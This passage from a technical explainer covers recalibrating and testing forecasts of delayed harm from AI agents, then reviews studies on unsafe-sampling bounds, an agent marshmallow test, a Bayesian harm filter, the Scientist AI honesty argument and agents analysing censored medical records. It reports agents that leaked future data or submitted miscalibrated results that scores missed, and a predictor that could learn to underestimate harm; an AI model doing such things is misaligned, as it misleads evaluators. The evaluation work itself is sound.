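Σ (f(t, rᵢ) − S̃ᵢ(t))²

over all cases and dates. S̃ᵢ(t) is a rough survival estimate for one case. It starts from the original prediction and adds a correction for the difference between recorded and predicted events, with more weight on times when few cases remain under observation. The estimate is "doubly robust", which means that it is right on average if either the original survival model or the model of censoring is right. A simpler version of the method uses only IPCW weights.

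They tested both versions on about 10,000 cancer patients, using 60% for training, 20% for calibration and 20% for testing. The calibration error in the table is the area between the cumulative distribution of the transformed event times and the diagonal, so 0 means perfect calibration.

| Method | Model using pathology reports | Model using gene activity |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0.067 | 0.037 |
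| Simple reweighted version | 0.076 | 0.070 |
| Doubly robust version | 0.054 | 0.035 |

The doubly robust version reduced the error by 19% for one model and 7% for the other. The simple version made both models worse and nearly doubled the second model's error, although it is meant to improve calibration.

The method preserves the order of the risk scores, although cases in the same pooled step receive the same probability. Its main drawback is that it needs a calibration set, which here takes a fifth of the patients. With rare harms the steps will be wide, because a few dozen harms are too few to estimate many distinct risk levels. The method also assumes that censoring is independent given the features. If the risk scores are in the wrong order, the recalibrated predictions still match the average risk at each predicted value in large samples, but actions with true risks of 1% and 9% can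 both receive a prediction of 5%.

### Conformal post-processing

Conformal methods also use cases held out from training, and adjust the predicted curves until each part contains the right share of outcomes. In conformalized survival distributions (CSD), Qi and colleagues adjust the curves horizontally. At each of several survival levels, such as 50%, they compare the time when each case's curve reaches that level with the time of its event. They then move that point on every curve by the same number of days, chosen so that the share of cases surviving past it matches the level (half of them at 50%). For censored cases, they draw possible event times from the Kaplan–Meier curve.

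The order of the predicted medians does not change, so the C-index based on them stays the same. On 11 medical datasets with seven prediction methods, CSD improved D-calibration in 68 of 76 comparisons, and significantly in 35 of those. The C-index was tied in 60 comparisons and never significantly worse.

Setting data aside can still weaken the original model. Qi and colleagues note that following the usual advice to reserve half of the data could reduce discrimination more than they want. They instead reuse the validation set (the cases developers keep for tuning the model), and they add the training data when the dataset is small. Reusing training data is less safe for the same reason that in-sample tests are less safe.

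CSD is poorly suited to rare harms. The Kaplan–Meier curve for the 1,000 actions ends at 93.7%, so almost every event time for the censored actions would be an extrapolation. The conditional version, CiPOT, avoids this extrapolation by moving the curves vertically. It collects the transformed event times and relabels them. In an example from the paper, a third of these values lie below 0.28, so a survival probability of 0.28 becomes 0.33 on every curve.

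CiPOT spreads censored cases evenly, as D-calibration does, so it corrects the predictions too little. For the 1,000 actions, it would count the 48 recorded harms and use the original prediction to add about 11 for the censored actions. This would raise the predicted risk from 5% to 5.9%, below the Kaplan–Meier estimate of 6.3%.

On 15 datasets, CiPOT improved overall calibration in 95 of 104 comparisons and calibration in the worst subgroup in 64 of 69. The C-index was tied in 75 comparisons, lower in 22 and higher in 7, with no significant differences. These calibration scores spread censored cases evenly, as CiPOT does, so they may overstate the improvement when many cases are censored. Jain and colleagues used a measure based on censoring weights and found smaller gains for CiPOT, from 0.067 to 0.063 for one model and from 0.037 to 0.036 for the other. They also found that CSD made calibration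 worse for both models.

The word "conditional" also overstates what the method can do for a flawed predictor. The guarantee for subgroups holds only in very large samples, and only if the original model would approach the true curves with enough data. CiPOT applies the same relabeling to every curve, so it cannot separate safe and risky actions that have identical predictions, which would require the missing feature.

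### Training with X-CAL

The repairs so far change a finished predictor. Goldstein, Han and colleagues (2021), in *X-CAL*, build calibration into the training. Their method minimizes

−log-likelihood + λ Σ (share of transformed times in bin k − width of bin k)²

where the sum is the D-calibration error and λ sets its weight. A transformed time is either in a bin or outside it, so a small change to the model usually has no effect on the count, and training would not know which way to adjust. X-CAL replaces the count with a smooth approximation.

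A small weight can improve calibration with little downside, but a large one can make the model lose most of its ability to rank cases. The table shows results for two models, one that predicts simulated event times from images of handwritten digits and one that predicts how long patients stay in intensive care.

| Weight λ | Digits: D-calibration error | Digits: C-index | Intensive care: D-calibration error | Intensive care: C-index |
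|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.392 | 0.902 | 0.859 | 0.625 |
| 1 | 0.074 | 0.873 | 0.639 | 0.639 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.696 | 0.046 | 0.555 |
| 1,000 | 0.007 | 0.573 | 0.005 | 0.506 |

At the largest weight, the intensive-care model ranks patients hardly better than chance. When Qi and colleagues tried X-CAL on their own datasets, the C-index fell to about 0.5 on two of them. The C-index fell much less for other models. For one model of brain cancer patients, it fell only from 0.828 to 0.824, while the D-calibration error fell from 0.009 to 0.005.

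X-CAL needs no separate calibration set, but developers have to retrain the model and use validation data to choose λ. Goldstein and colleagues warn that it also shares D-calibration's weakness under heavy censoring. In the earlier low-risk example, where 75 harms occurred instead of the predicted 50, the penalty would be only 0.0006, below the lowest value that any of the three brain cancer models reached (0.002). A penalty that small would do almost nothing during training to correct a predictor that misses a third of all harm.

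### Testing a repaired predictor on new actions

A repaired predictor fits the record that developers used to repair it. After the baseline shift, the expected number of harms among the 1,000 actions is exactly 48, the number recorded, so a test of the overall level gives a p-value of 1 whatever the true risk was.

The test has to use new actions, and the predictions have to be saved after the repair is final. If evaluators can't wait another 90 days, they can set aside part of the existing record for the test before the repair begins. Actions from the same incident or training run should stay on the same side of the split, or the test cases will partly repeat the ones used for the repair.

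Developers can also make a test set less reliable by reusing it. Suppose a flawed predictor has a 20% chance of passing, and developers submit ten flawed versions, each tested on a separate record. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Reusing a single record makes this chance harder to calculate and lets developers learn which errors the record contains. Evaluators should therefore report how many versions the developers tried.

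Even a good recalibration leaves some error. A factor θ estimated from 48 harms has a standard error of about 14%, so the new prediction of 6.2% will typically be off by almost a percentage point. A large enough test would reject that prediction, so an equivalence margin is more useful here than a test of perfect calibration.

If a model trained with X-CAL passes D-calibration on new actions, the pass is evidence that its transformed harm times are close to uniform. A pass by a model that nobody had tuned to the test would also give some indirect evidence that the model is good in other ways, because it would often have to be roughly right to pass. Training for the test removes this indirect evidence, since the model can reach uniformity through errors that cancel between groups. The same applies to conformal methods, which also aim at D-calibration, and to choosing among models by their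 ICI.

Evaluators should therefore judge such a predictor with a test that was not used to develop it. After X-CAL or conformal post-processing, they could use GND within groups of predicted risk at day 90, and compare predicted and observed risk in subgroups they did not disclose to the developers.

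## What has been tested on AI systems so far

Most evidence for these methods comes from medical records and simulations, but four studies have addressed parts of the problem using AI systems. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) predicts how many responses a language model will give before an unsafe one. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) uses survival curves to describe when agents abandon a task. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* includes a simulated test of its harm filter. In *Auto-MD-bench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026), AI agents built survival models for patients.

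None of the four compares a predicted harm curve with harms that deployed AI agents caused weeks later.

| Study | What it predicts or describes | Why follow-up ends | What it checks | Main difference from a 90-day harm forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidov and colleagues | Number of responses up to the first unsafe one | Sampling budget | Coverage of a lower bound | A classifier judges each response at once |
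| Bogdanov and colleagues | Step at which an agent takes an early reward | The run ends at step 20 | Differences between conditions | The event is not a harm |
| *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* | Upper bound on the probability of harm from the next action | No censoring of harm | How often the bound is high enough | Harm is simulated and immediate |
| Zhou and colleagues | Survival curves of patients | End of medical follow-up | Ranking and calibration | The outcomes are illness and death, not harm by AI |

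### Responses before an unsafe one

A language model can give different responses to the same prompt, so a prompt that gets nine harmless answers may get an unsafe one on the tenth attempt. Davidov and colleagues define the time-to-unsafe-sampling, T, as the number of attempts up to and including the first unsafe response. If every response has the same independent probability p of being unsafe, then

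P(T > t) = (1 − p)ᵗ

which is a survival curve with a constant hazard. When p is one in a million, ten attempts per prompt will reveal an unsafe response for only about one prompt in 100,000. The other records are right-censored at ten.

The researchers set C, the number of attempts each prompt gets, before sampling starts and base it only on the prompt. This makes censoring independent by design, which evaluators of deployed agents can rarely guarantee.

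The method aims for a lower bound L(x) that T reaches or exceeds for 90% of prompts. It has four steps:

1. Train a model to estimate quantiles of T. The quantile q_τ(x) is the number of attempts by which prompt x has a probability τ of having produced an unsafe response.
2. On separate calibration prompts, estimate how often the first unsafe response comes before q_τ(x).
3. Choose the largest τ for which this error rate stays at or below 10%, at that value and all smaller ones.
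4. For a new prompt, report the quantile at that τ as the lower bound.

The second step uses only prompts with enough attempts to settle the question:

error rate = (1/n) Σ wᵢ 1{min(Tᵢ, Cᵢ) < q_τ(xᵢ) ≤ Cᵢ}

The weight wᵢ is one over the probability that prompt i gets at least q_τ(xᵢ) attempts. This is an IPCW weight, but it doesn't have to be estimated because the researchers chose the probabilities.

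Each calibration prompt gets either no attempts or a full allotment of f(x) attempts, and the probability of getting the allotment is set to make the average weight as small as the budget allows. Unless a probability reaches its limit of 1, the best probability is proportional to 1/√f(x). Suppose half of the prompts need 25 attempts and half need 400, and the budget is 50 attempts per prompt on average. The best probabilities are then 80% and 20%, with an average weight of 3.1. Giving every prompt the same probability, 23.5%, would use the same budget but raise the average weight to 4.25 and make the estimated error rate noisier.

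### What the guarantee covers, and the results

Davidov and colleagues prove that the bound works for any language model, however poor the quantile estimates are. The guarantee has some slack, though. With probability at least 1 − δ over the data, coverage is at least 90% minus

√((2γ² + 5) × log(1/δ) / n)

where γ is the largest possible weight and n is the number of calibration prompts. With 20,000 prompts and δ = 5%, the slack is 3 percentage points if γ = 1 but 18 points if γ = 10. In the second case, the theorem guarantees coverage of only 72%.

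In practice, coverage was much closer to the target. The main experiment used 99,442 sentences from RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset of sentence openings that can lead to toxic completions. Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model, generated about 30 million completions, and the Detoxify classifier labeled each one as toxic or not. The optimized method stayed near 90% coverage at every budget. Without calibration, the bounds were too cautious on this dataset and failed to reach valid coverage on simulated prompts. A simpler scheme, which set the number of attempts at random regardless of the prompt, gave invalid bounds when the budget was small.

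All of this depends on the classifier's labels, which the researchers treated as correct because nobody could check millions of completions by hand. The guarantee also assumes that new prompts come from the same distribution as the calibration prompts.

### Why correct coverage is weaker than a calibrated curve

A lower bound gives only one point on a survival curve. Suppose each response to one prompt has an independent 1% chance of being unsafe. The chance of ten safe responses in a row is 90.4%, so 11 is a valid 90% lower bound for T, the number of attempts up to and including the first unsafe response. The same bound is valid for a second prompt that has a 9.6% chance of producing an unsafe response in the first ten attempts and no chance after that. After 100 attempts, the risk is 63% for the first prompt and still 9.6% for the second. A test of the whole curve could detect this difference,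 which a test of the bound's coverage cannot.

A method can also achieve the right coverage with uninformative bounds. A bound of 1 is never wrong, since an unsafe response cannot come before the first attempt. If a method gave a bound of 1 to a randomly chosen 90% of prompts and an absurdly high bound to the rest, its coverage would be about 90%, but its bounds would contain no information about any prompt. Davidov and colleagues therefore also report the average size of their bounds, which grew with the sampling budget.

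The bigger problem for a safety filter is that coverage is an average over all prompts. Davidov and colleagues warn that coverage may not be 90% among prompts selected for their especially low or high bounds. A filter selects prompts this way when it allows those with high bounds and blocks the others.

A harm forecast that gives an action a 5% risk within 90 days also sets a 95% lower bound of 90 days on the time to harm. An evaluator could use the method to produce such bounds, measured in days. The censoring would be much harder to handle, because logs end for reasons the evaluator did not choose. A deployed action also happens only once, whereas the researchers could run a test prompt up to 2,400 times and see how often it went wrong.

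### Agent runs that end at step 20

Bogdanov and colleagues adapted the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one marshmallow now or wait and get two, for language models. At each of 20 steps, the model could claim a small reward, which ended the run, or keep waiting for a larger one. They ran the test 84,540 times with eight models and varied the instructions, for example by telling the model to act as a child or an older person. Runs without a claim are right-censored at step 20.

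Of all the runs, 14,025 (16.6%) ended in a claim. The paper reports 17.6%, apparently because it averages over experimental conditions with different numbers of runs. About 6.2% of agents claimed at the first step. With a constant hazard, about 1% would have claimed at each step, so anyone who assumed a constant hazard would have badly underestimated the early risk.

Other timing figures are inconsistent. According to the paper, the median claim came at about step 17, and runs lasted 16.5 steps on average. If 82% of runs went to the end and half of the others lasted at least 17 steps, the average would be above 17. Averaging over conditions may explain this too.

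To see which conditions mattered, the researchers fitted a hazard model:

log(h(t) / (1 − h(t))) = αₜ + xβ

Here h(t) is the probability of a claim at step t if the agent has made none before, αₜ is the baseline for step t, and x describes the instructions and the language model. Acting as a child multiplied the odds of a claim at each step by 8.65, compared with acting as an adult.

Bogdanov and colleagues use the hazard model to estimate the effect of each condition in past runs. They do not use it to forecast each run and compare the forecast with the outcome. If it were used that way, the hazard model would probably get the timing wrong, because it gives every language model the same pattern of risk over time, only scaled up or down. In the Kaplan–Meier curves, the patterns differ. GPT-4o-mini had a nearly flat hazard, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had an early spike, and Llama 3.1 8B had both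 an early and a late peak. A-calibration, applied to each language model separately, should detect such an error.

The dataset's 14,025 events, far more than most medical studies have, would be an advantage in a calibration test. But the dataset would not test how well a method handles incomplete follow-up, because apart from 15 invalid runs, every agent was followed until it made a claim or reached the last step. The Kaplan–Meier estimate is therefore just the proportion of agents still waiting. In half of the conditions, agents could see what others had done, so evaluators would have to treat those runs as linked.

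### A bound on the probability of harm

The filter in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* uses an upper bound on the probability of harm instead of a best estimate. It starts from a set of theories about how the world works, each of which assigns a probability of harm to an action. Bayes' rule gives more weight to theories that explain the data well. Averaging the theories could be dangerous if the others outweigh the correct one, so the filter uses the plausible theory that assigns the highest probability of harm.

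A theory counts as plausible if it has at least a share α of the combined weight of itself and all theories with more weight. The main result for data that need not be independent is that, if

α < δ × (prior probability of the true theory)

then with probability at least 1 − δ the highest harm probability among the plausible theories is never below the true one, at any time. This requires the true theory to be in the set from the start, with a prior probability above zero.

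The experiment tested this on an agent that chose among ten options for up to 25 rounds. The payoffs depended on ten hidden yes-or-no values, so there were 1,024 equally likely theories of what those values were. A payoff above a certain limit caused an explosion and ended the episode, so the most rewarding options were also the most dangerous.

α has to be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005, for a 95% guarantee. The theorem provides no guarantee when α is above 1/1,024. With α close to 0, the filter overestimated harm and rejected almost every action, so the agent stayed safe but earned little. Explosions were frequent when α was close to 1.

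In a separate run of 10,000 episodes without the filter, the bound held much more often than the theorem required at larger values of α. But it held mostly for the less dangerous actions. When an action had a true 50% chance of causing an explosion, a large α usually led to an underestimate of that chance, which can't be seen from the overall success rate alone.

Even a filter that used the true probabilities let many explosions happen when it allowed actions with a risk of up to 10%. If every action carried a 10% risk, the risk of at least one explosion over 25 actions would be 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%.

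Evaluators should also test an upper bound differently from a calibrated prediction, by checking whether the observed risk is significantly higher than the average bound. If the bound is 12% and 5% of actions cause harm, a calibration test would reject the bound even though it is correct. For the 1,000 actions with incomplete follow-up, a stated bound of 5% would pass the upper-bound test, with a one-sided p-value of 0.08.

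In the simulation, everyone knows right away whether an explosion occurred. When harm is delayed, the data may not reveal what the predictor has learned to forecast. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* compares two theories, one about when harm occurs and one about when somebody records it. Both fit the data equally well as long as the recording works, but the second fits better if it fails. A predictor trained on a record like that of the Medicare breach could therefore learn to forecast reported harm rather than harm itself, and a calibration test on the same kind of record would not reveal the mistake.

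### Scientist AI and the honest predictor

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed a research plan for "Scientist AI", a harm-predicting guardrail that would explain the world instead of pursuing goals. They argue that its training objective has a single best solution, so more computing power should bring its probabilities closer to the correct ones.

Under the plan, the system could predict what would happen if it did not exist or had no effect, to prevent its forecasts from influencing events. If operators read such a forecast and react to it, that assumption no longer holds, so a fair test would have to use saved predictions that nobody acted on.

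Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, develop a formal safety argument for the predictor at the center of this plan. They call a predictor dangerous if deploying it, even behind its own harm filter, would raise the odds of a harmful event by more than a set amount. Their theorem says that

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

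R is the largest share of predictors that are dangerous at any level of training error, before training favors some predictors over others. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. As an invented example, if R were one in a million and C were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most 0.1%. The paper argues that both R and C should be small. A dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and training never rewards it for doing so.

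The theorem does not cover honest mistakes from a lack of data or computing power, which could lead a predictor to give a risk of 2% when the true risk is 5%. A separate argument about accuracy relies on the predictor approaching the probabilities that follow from its prior beliefs and its data. Those probabilities can be wrong if the data contain too little about a hazard, and the paper leaves that question open. It also lists requirements for the system's first stage, which separates facts from claims people have made, but does not give a finished algorithm for it. So there is no complete system yet whose forecasts anyone could compare with harms 90 days later.

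The safety argument would also restrict how developers use such a comparison. Training must not reward or select a predictor because of what happened after its deployment, since this could teach it to influence events. Bengio and colleagues rule out choosing among versions by their errors after deployment. Later outcomes may enter the dataset for a future training run, but only as ordinary observations. Replacing a predictor with another version whenever it fails a 90-day calibration test seems to break this requirement. Testing saved predictions that nobody acted on would largely avoid the problem, because those predictions have no consequences that selection could favor.

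### AI agents that analyze censored records

Cleaning the record and fitting the curves for a calibration analysis takes a lot of work, so people may want an AI agent to do it. Zhou and colleagues tested four agents on similar work in medicine. The agents had 12 hours per attempt at each of 15 prediction tasks, seven of which used censored survival data. In the main experiment, all four agents used the language model Qwen3.8 Flash.

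Eight of the 79 valid survival submissions handled censoring incorrectly. Some counted censored patients as deaths, some counted them as survivors at later dates, and some used the wrong censoring weights. All eight still scored higher than a simple baseline model. The score was a version of the C-index, which measures ranking, so it did not reveal the errors.

The agents' predictions were also less well calibrated than the baseline's. Zhou and colleagues compared predicted survival with Kaplan–Meier estimates in ten groups at each of three dates. The mean gap on the survival tasks was 2.7 percentage points for the baseline and between 4.5 and 7.6 points for the four agents. Like the ICI, this measure is above zero even for a perfect model, but this bias affects the baseline too.

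The worst case was a task on breast cancer deaths in an American registry. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had a slightly better C-index than the baseline (0.872 against 0.862), but its calibration error averaged 25 points over three attempts, compared with 0.7 for the baseline. A weakness of the registry tasks is that they treat deaths from other causes as censoring rather than as competing events.

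Across all 15 tasks, most of the excess calibration error came from a few attempts in which the agent averaged patients' ranks and submitted the result as probabilities, but ranking above 90% of patients does not mean having a 90% risk. On a task about hospital readmission, adding calibration to the stated goal cut the average error from 17.2 to 1.6 points without making the ranking worse. The error under the original goal varied greatly between attempts, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

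Some agents also used information from the future. Zhou and colleagues removed the later hours from patients' records and reran the code of 13 submissions that were supposed to give hourly warnings of sepsis. Three of them had used the removed hours for earlier predictions or alarms. In a harm record, the equivalent mistake would be to compute an action's predicted curve from logs written after the action.

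Evaluators who use an agent for the analysis can first test it on records with known answers. For the 1,000 actions with incomplete follow-up, the correct answer is 6.3%, and an answer of 4.8% or 9.0% would show that the agent had mishandled the censored actions. The version of the record that distinguishes agents with and without internet access tests whether the analysis uses the weights correctly, and the answer there should be 7.2%. Evaluators should change the numbers for each test, in case the agent has seen the published answers.
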